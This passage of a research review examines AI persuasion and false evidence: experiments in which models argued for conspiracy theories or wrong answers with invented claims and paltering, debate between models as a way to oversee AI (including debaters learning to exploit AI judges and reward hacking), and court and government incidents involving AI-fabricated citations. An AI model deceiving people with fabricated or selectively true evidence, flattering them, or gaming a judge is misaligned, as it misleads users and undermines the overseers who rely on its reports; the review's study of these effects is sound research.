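| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so people who talked to it came to believe the theory less. It behaved much as GPT-4o did when told to be accurate, even without that instruction. The other three models raised belief more than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much.

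Among those three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect. Gemini's effect was smaller partly because it didn't argue for the theory in 12% of conversations, so the three may be about equally persuasive when they comply. Three models are too few to establish how false claims relate to persuasion, but if false claims made a model much more persuasive, Gemini and Grok should have had larger effects than Claude.

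The truth also had a clear advantage in what people said they would share. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for the theory from Claude or Grok, that share rose by less than nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation, but nobody in the experiment published anything.

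### Correcting the deception

The researchers corrected everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim.

The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, leaving it about six points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended about three points below where it started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails finished at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory received the same kind of correction, and the earlier fall in their belief remained. So the correction didn't simply reverse the effect of whatever people had just heard.

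Few people deceived outside an experiment would get such a thorough correction. It came within minutes, from a source that had full information about what the first model had said and why. Learning of the deception may itself have turned some people against the theory. Even so, belief in the theory ended at about 49 in the first experiment, compared with 43 among people who had heard arguments against it from the start.

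An argument made of true but selective claims contains few false claims for this type of correction to rebut. The correction would have to supply the missing context instead.

Correcting participants immediately also prevents researchers from learning how long the false beliefs would have lasted. *Tailored Truths* had the same limitation because its researchers told participants about the fabricated statistics as soon as they finished.

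### Persuading believers with accurate evidence

More is known about how long the effects of accurate arguments last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes. A control group discussed firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

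Participants' belief in their conspiracy theories fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The first experiment's effect was just as large two months later, whereas most of the opinion change in Hackenburg's experiments had faded by then or soon after. It isn't clear why the effect lasted so much longer, but it may be because people can hear new arguments about government policy every week and seldom hear any about their particular conspiracy theory.

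A professional fact-checker assessed all the claims in 11 conversations, one representative conversation from each of 11 groups of theories. Of the 128 claims, the fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This accuracy is much higher than GPT-4o's when it had permission to invent evidence, but the sample is small. Even if about 2% of such claims were false, a sample of 128 independent claims would contain no false ones about one time in thirteen.

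A few participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, so the model was in effect arguing for something false. Their belief didn't measurably fall. The estimate is a rise of 6.5 points, but with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that ratings taken before and after a conversation leave out much of what happens during it. They read the transcripts of the 2024 experiments and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some called the chatbot naive or biased, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer". Belief could fall on average even if some people came away more convinced, or would distrust the next chatbot they met.

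Wardle and colleagues also point out that one paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words of conversation, so it is hard to say what persuaded people. Besides giving evidence, the model asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised their views, as counsellors do.

### Which ingredients matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) addressed the second objection by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to different versions. The normal version reduced belief by 10.9 points. The effect was similar when the model aimed to inform instead of persuade (11.6), when the conversation was presented as a debate (11.9), and when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds (9.1).

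Only the instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning clearly weakened the effect, with belief falling by just 3.8 points. Under that instruction, the model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. Rapport seems to matter little, because the version that aimed to inform showed much less of it and was no less persuasive.

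A further version roughly halved the length of the model's replies and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, with no sign that the shorter replies were less persuasive. At Hackenburg's lower estimate of 0.17 points per claim, the cut would have reduced the effect by about 1.4 points, which the margin of error just allows. At his higher estimate of 0.3 points per claim, the reduction would have been about 2.5 points, which falls outside the margin. When someone has already explained why they believe something, the choice of evidence may matter more than the amount.

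These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the normal effect, so the other ingredients may have made smaller contributions. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

None of this answers the objection about people who resist. As Wardle and colleagues would expect, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, by about two points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. In the conspiracy experiments that varied the side argued, people with more trust in AI were also easier to persuade in both directions, by false arguments as well as true ones.

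*Just the Facts* also didn't vary whether the evidence was true. It shows that a conversation needs evidence and reasoning to be persuasive, but convincing fabricated evidence might also work.

### Do invented statistics add force?

People usually cite two studies to support the idea that invented evidence is especially persuasive. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of getting models to write persuasive arguments. According to *Tailored Truths*, the most persuasive method let the model make up facts, statistics and credible-looking sources. The arguments were about emerging issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration.

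This is evidence that permission to deceive can produce the most convincing text. It doesn't show that the made-up facts persuaded readers, because a model allowed to deceive may also write more confidently and with fewer qualifications. People reading about an unfamiliar issue also have little knowledge to help them recognise a false figure. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

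*Tailored Truths* tested invented statistics on 33 people. Each person debated GPT-4o-mini four times and read two written arguments, rating their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each debate or argument. The table shows how far the debates moved opinions towards the model's side.

| Debate | Average change |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 |
| Statistics, invented if necessary | 0.82 |
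| Personalised | 0.48 |
| Statistics and personalisation | 1.15 |

Statistics alone made almost no difference. The combination did best, but it also used a different procedure, in which one copy of the model suggested how to approach the user, a second supplied statistics to fit that approach, and a third wrote the reply. The extra planning could explain the gain just as well as the statistics could. None of the debates required genuine statistics, so the experiment can't show whether invented ones work better than real ones.

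The experiment is also very small. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.45 points. If the averages are independent, the margin for the difference between any two debates is about 0.64 points, or 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect almost as large as the rise in belief in the second conspiracy experiment. The 0.37-point gap between the combined debate and the plain one is well within the 0.64-point margin.

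Some of the statistics were also irrelevant to the listener. One participant wanted companies to be more open about their effect on the climate, and the model responded with figures on how much the reporting would cost the companies.

### Why the results differ

These findings seem to conflict with Hackenburg's result that telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. But Hackenburg's model was already making many false claims, and the instruction to fabricate raised their share by only 2.5 percentage points. In arguments for the conspiracies, the instruction to be accurate lowered the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. That change is nearly seven times as large, so an effect of false claims on persuasion would be easier to detect, though the two studies used slightly different cutoff scores for counting a claim as false.

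But the loss of false claims alone may not explain the weaker arguments in the third experiment. At about 12 relevant claims per conversation, the number of false claims fell from nearly three to fewer than one. If losing those two claims caused the whole 4.3-point drop when the model did argue for the theory, each was worth about two points, several times Hackenburg's estimate for an average claim. Perhaps a few inventions, such as a leaked document that proves the plot, were especially persuasive. Or the instruction to be accurate may also have made the model more cautious, so that it added caveats and sounded less confident. The persuasive but accurate conversations in the second experiment fit the caution explanation better.

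The subject probably matters too. A model can fill an argument on either side of carbon emissions policy with true claims, so it gains little by inventing more. When the conclusion is false, it may run out of good true evidence and need fabrication or paltering. This would explain why requiring accuracy weakened the model's arguments for the conspiracy theories but not its arguments against them. A single experiment that gave models the same instruction to be accurate on both policy questions and conspiracy theories would test this explanation.

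## Experiments on advice and debate before a decision

The conspiracy experiments measured how strongly people believed something. When people have to choose between a right and a wrong answer, researchers can measure the harm from false evidence more directly, by counting wrong choices.

### One adviser, five conversations

Cameron Jones and colleagues took this approach in the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubled in size every day for ten days, and participants had to choose whether it was half its final size on day five or day nine (the correct answer). Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse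 than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. It argued for an assigned answer, and the models' instructions allowed them to say false things. In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

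The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question the person was least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Same, without feedback | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Question the person was surest of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
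| 3. Same, without feedback | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 is the most informative, because it assigned feedback at random and participants had already answered its last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser was therefore always wrong in the fifth conversation, whatever its record. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67% of people to give up their correct answer, compared with only 21% for an adviser that had been wrong four times, with the same feedback.

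Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser misled 48% of people and the previously reliable one misled 38%, a gap that could be due to chance. Feedback thus protected people from the consistently wrong adviser, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable when the previously reliable one was wrong.

People trusted the adviser even before it had a track record. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls only when people find out about errors. Outside an experiment, that may take years or never happen, as with career or financial advice.

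Some participants in the third experiment saw only the message "The correct answer is" followed by the assigned answer. This message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The comparison shows that arguing for an answer is more persuasive than only asserting it, but not how much of the difference comes from false evidence, since the adviser could also reason fluently and answer objections.

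Participants sometimes noticed a problem without acting on it. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. They were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. People who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting bad advice, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better.

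The experiments probably exaggerate the danger in some ways. Participants could not look anything up and earned nothing extra for correct answers, and most were students at one university. Advice also helped when it was mostly right. In the fourth experiment, advisers argued for the correct answer in about three-quarters of the first four conversations, and participants' accuracy on those questions rose from 50% to 69%.

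### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments and compared true and false arguments in conversations where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Models arguing for the right answer persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them, and models arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 71%.

Truth's advantage was larger when people were more confident in their answer. It was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. More confident people were harder to mislead when they were right, but almost as easy to correct when they were wrong. Confidence is still a weak defence, because 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and people tend to ask an AI system about things they are unsure of.

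Discussion seems to give true positions an advantage over false ones. In the third experiment, the message alone was no more persuasive when it was true. But among people who disagreed with the model, conversations without feedback persuaded 81% when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. False positions can be hard to defend under questioning. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough was half its final size on day five. Newer models may concede less often. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, though the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then.

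Human advisers gained more from being right than GPT-5 did, though the difference could be due to chance. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. But human advisers were especially bad at arguing against a correct answer that they had given themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time, whereas a model has less difficulty doing this, or none.

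### False statements and merely misleading ones

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the contents of all 3,563 conversations. Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and 7% when defending a right one. They made true but misleading statements, known as paltering, in 68% and 5% of these conversations, respectively. Only 51 conversations (1.4%) contained paltering without false statements.

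Paltering may be more common in other settings than the 1.4% found here, because these models had permission to lie and few true facts support the claim that a doubling starter reaches half its size on day five. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it argued for conspiracy theories using mostly true statements. The 1.4% figure is also uncertain, because two researchers who labelled a sample of the conversations by hand agreed only weakly about which statements were misleading.

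The odds of persuasion were about 50% higher when advisers made misleading statements, and flattery had a similar association with persuasion. These are correlations, and an adviser may flatter people because they have started to agree.

Advisers also sometimes gave false evidence for correct answers. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth reduced to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest on that scale as 0.15 mm, nearly four times the correct figure, while arguing for the correct answer. One human adviser claimed that Everest "isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of the conversations in which it argued for the correct answer, compared with 35% for human advisers.

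### Summaries that change a decision

A model can also influence a choice without taking a side. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people made different choices after reading a model's summary of a product review instead of the review itself. In the experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

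An ordinary summary is likely to have a much smaller effect, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's tone. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports how often the tone changed in summaries of 1,000 electronics reviews. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned a negative review into a positive summary only 1.4% of the time. Its most common change was from positive to neutral, at 7.4%. Altogether, it made the tone more positive in 7.9% of summaries and more negative in 8.1%, so there is no reason to expect its summaries to increase sales on average.

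Newer models did not necessarily do better. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that Google's Gemma-3-27B changed the tone of 26.5% of product reviews, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The experiment measured a change of tone, which may not involve any false statement. For example, a summary can leave out a reviewer's complaint about the battery and still be accurate in every sentence. The result is therefore better evidence about selective reporting than about hallucination. The models hallucinated 60% of the time in a separate test, in which they had to say whether news stories from after their training were true, but Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that rate for questions about the products.

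### Adding an opponent

A lone adviser can invent a fact without anyone there to object. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

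Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, added a safeguard against invented quotations. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that debate helped both human and AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

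Verification prevents a debater from passing off invented words as part of the text, but it can't show whether a quotation is fair, so it works best alongside an opponent who can supply missing context. Suppose a character in a story says, "I loved the house until I saw the cellar." A debater who wants to prove that she liked the house can quote "I loved the house," and the quotation will be marked as verified. An opponent can quote the rest of the sentence, also verified, but in consultancy, which has no opponent, the judge might never learn of it.

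The check also works only when there is an agreed text to compare quotations against. In an argument about public health, someone first has to find the source, and a word-for-word match doesn't show whether the source is true or whether a paraphrase of it is accurate.

### What debate did for human judges

Two studies tested debate on factual questions closer to everyday arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite.

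Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike Khan's debaters, they had no text that the judge couldn't see. Each judge saw one debate or one consultancy. The table shows how often judges in the two studies gave the right answer.

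| Study | Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, accuracy rose after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. The COVID-19 study reports a 15.2-point benefit for judges with mainstream views, which is the gap between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points compared with before the debate. Sceptics gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

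In consultancy, judges who disagreed with the consultant were more likely to change their answer when the consultant was right (75%) than when the consultant was wrong (51%). Accuracy still fell because more of these judges had started out right (140) than wrong (83).

Debate made such reversals less common. Among judges who started with the right answer, 12% to 20% abandoned it after a debate and 27% to 41% after a consultancy, depending on their initial confidence.

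One objection to this comparison is that the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, much more often than most real advisers do. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. At these rates, if judges trusted it the same amount, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have made them as accurate as debate did, and a more reliable one would have made them more accurate. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser may be trying to mislead, or when nobody knows how reliable it is.

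The measured gain was larger in the study by Carro and colleagues, but the judges started below 50%, and guessing the second time would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, modestly better than guessing. The study had about 90 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies, so the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance. The clearest evidence is the statistically significant change within the debate group.

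Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, too, judges who remained wrong often became more confident after consultancy. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. In the pooled data of Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Combining several people's judgments also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted votes weighted by confidence, groups improved from 46% before the debates to 65% after. Further discussion among the judges did not improve the results, which suggests that an organisation could have several people read a debate separately and vote without meeting.

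### Why an opponent may not expose false evidence

These gains do not show that the debaters caught each other's fabricated evidence, because hearing the case for the other answer may help a judge even if neither side corrects a false claim. Researchers could test this directly by planting false claims in one side's argument, then recording whether the opponent challenged them and whether those challenges changed the judge's mind.

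Challenges probably wouldn't always work. Suppose one debater says that a trial in Lund found that masks halved infections, but the trial doesn't exist. The opponent can say so, but a judge who can't look it up can't tell who is right, because a debater who wrongly denied the existence of a real trial would sound the same.

Rebutting a false claim also takes longer than making one. The invented trial takes about ten words to describe, while an honest reply would have to explain which trials exist and what they found. With 100 words per turn, the opponent could spend most of a turn rebutting one false claim, and the first debater could then make another. Even if the judge has web search, checking each claim may take many minutes, as it did in the expert fact-checks described earlier.

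Both sides may also invent evidence. A debater whose only aim is to win could answer a fictitious trial with one of its own, and the judge would see two cases that appear well sourced. The method relies on the judge rewarding honesty enough to make it the better strategy. Carro and colleagues cite mixed evidence on training models through debate. In one study, debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge, although training against that judge also made them more accurate at mathematics. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

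### AI systems as judges of evidence

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use models instead. Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debates to several AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
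| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the judges could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little, and a good argument for the wrong answer could mislead them. The judges in Khan's experiment couldn't know the story in advance, so they had more to learn from a debate.

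Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to start from a true or a false belief about the subject. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the model started from a true belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the model started from a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with debate raising its accuracy from 4% to 20% when it started from a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told judges both to adopt the belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that ignored good evidence may have been following the first instruction.

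Using several copies of one model as judges brought little benefit. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In discussions without forced consensus, a judge who alone had the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because different models make different mistakes. But the judges' simulated backgrounds also varied in those panels, so the mix of models may not explain all of the difference.

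The COVID-19 study was more favourable to AI judges. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for models without such a role. Some of that accuracy may come from what the models already knew about the pandemic, and prior knowledge probably also helped the judges in the later study.

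A judge also has to resist sources that merely look authoritative. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models arguments about 107 contentious issues, from vaccine mandates to whether golf is a sport. An authoritative source could easily change which side a model took. These were matters of opinion and the arguments were genuine, so changing sides was not an error, but it means that anyone who controls the sources an AI system reads can influence its conclusions. The paper also cites research in which rewriting a source to include statistics and quotations raised its rank in AI-powered search, which rewards publishers for adding statistics, whether true or not.

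### Do good debaters understand the debate?

If a model can win a debate without understanding which reasons support its conclusion, winning is a poor measure of the quality of its evidence. de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* with 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The debating models were from the GPT-4 generation. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some debaters were models, judged whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, and who won. In the debates between people and models, they rated 51% of the models' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's.

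Four other models then assessed the same transcripts, and their verdicts often differed from the annotators'. The models often reported that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some. They also chose the second debater as the winner 62% of the time, whereas the annotators chose the two sides almost equally often and called 24% of the debates a draw. On average, the models' chosen winner was the side they had given more points 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

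de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can sustain a convincing debate without knowing what it is talking about. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that models which debate well can be poor at assessing debates. They describe the models' agreement with the annotators as near chance, but on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0 to 0.6. GPT-4o reached the highest value when it judged whether reasons were consistent and relevant. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately about who had won (0.41), so some of the models' disagreement with them was about questions without a clear answer. The models that assessed the debates were also different from the ones that took part, and none of them had to check whether a reason was true.

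## False evidence found in courts, official reports and research papers

The judges in the debate experiments mostly could not look up what a debater claimed. Court judges, prosecutors and journal reviewers can, and checking evidence is part of their work, but they still miss some false evidence.

### The first well-known court case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a document that cited several favourable court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

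Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes how fake cases ended up in a court filing. Steven Schwartz wrote the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after checking only that it read well. Schwartz testified that he couldn't find the full text of *Varghese*, one of the fake cases, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to get and "just never thought it could be made up".

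Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers had looked up the decisions and listed seven that they couldn't find. Castel searched too, then ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* excerpt named real judges, but its docket number and its place in the law reports belonged to other cases. It began as a claim about a man's death and turned into a claim by a different man who had missed a flight because of overbooking.

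Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned them. They also had to write to each judge they had falsely named as an author of the fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The lawyers defending Schwartz's firm then accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, but soon corrected it.

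### Counting the court cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting similar decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

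| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The two 2025 figures come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). In it, eDiscovery Today questioned whether Charlotin was simply getting better at finding cases, since that should also have turned up more from 2023 and 2024.

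Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026. Most of them (885) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

The number of new cases may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's figures for the first three quarters of 2026 as 462, 435 and 376, followed by 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

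The counts for recent quarters will rise, however, as Charlotin finds more older decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 719 cases in January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), so Charlotin has since added at least 225 older ones. Another 59 cases would bring the third quarter level with the second. The fourth quarter is so far behind that a fall is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

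Counts for the UK are much smaller. The count in barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October, including suspected cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

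### When a decision had already relied on it

In *Mata*, the fake cases came to light before they could affect a ruling. Two cases from the US state of Georgia went further.

In the first, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused, in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers commonly do in many state courts. The wife pointed out the fictitious cases when she appealed. Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the lawyer.

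The second case concerned Hannah Payne, whom a jury had convicted of murder. A prosecutor opposed her request for a new trial with a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real ones that didn't support the argument, and the trial court relied on the brief when it denied the request. In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court threw out that decision and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The trial court must now reconsider Payne's request.

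In England, a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent judgment, *R v J*, three times. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error only after the CPS gave them the record in October (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution*, 2026). The senior lawyer said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had made no difference to the outcome.

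*The Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI. Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that this was the second such incident at the CPS.

### False quotations from real cases

Looking up only the names of cases would miss some false evidence. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a brief. Nearly all the quotations were attributed to real decisions. The brief also said that one decision had reversed a penalty when it had upheld one.

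The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Her side had won the appeal a month earlier, but the quotations probably did not influence the result, because the court had spotted them before it ruled.

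Elrod observed that the problem now often takes this form, "rather than the more easily recognizable fake cases". In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the opposing party noticed similar fabricated quotations and misrepresented rulings in a US government lawyer's filing, and the court confirmed them. Such faults don't prove that a lawyer used AI, since people also misquote.

A lawyer can remove the obvious sign of an error without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* deleted the quotation marks around fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

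### Official reports and police work

Official reports often depend on outsiders to check their citations, whereas in court the other side has a reason to check every one. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the welfare system, after Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government department said that the recommendations had not changed.

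In May 2025, the "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a US government report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the report did not exist. Trump officials downplayed the fake citations, according to a *Science* headline cited in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The White House replaced the report with a corrected version.

In autumn 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The West Midlands Police intelligence behind the ban mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of Parliament that the error came from a web search, then admitted in January 2026 that it came from Microsoft's Copilot, and retired soon afterwards. The nonexistent match was one of several items in the intelligence,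 so it is unclear whether officials would have imposed the ban without it.

In another police case, an officer gave Copilot a victim's interview and asked for a personal statement designed "to achieve the highest sentence" and make the judge weep. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the statement drew on what the victim had said. The offender, who was serving 44 months, complained about it when he tried to appeal. The Court of Appeal turned down his application but condemned the officer's method. No falsehood in the statement was proven, and a fact-check might have found nothing wrong with it.

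### How to tell an invented reference from a typing error

Research papers allow a more systematic count of false references, because they list their sources in a standard form and researchers can look up millions of them. But authors misspelled titles long before language models existed, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model invented the reference.

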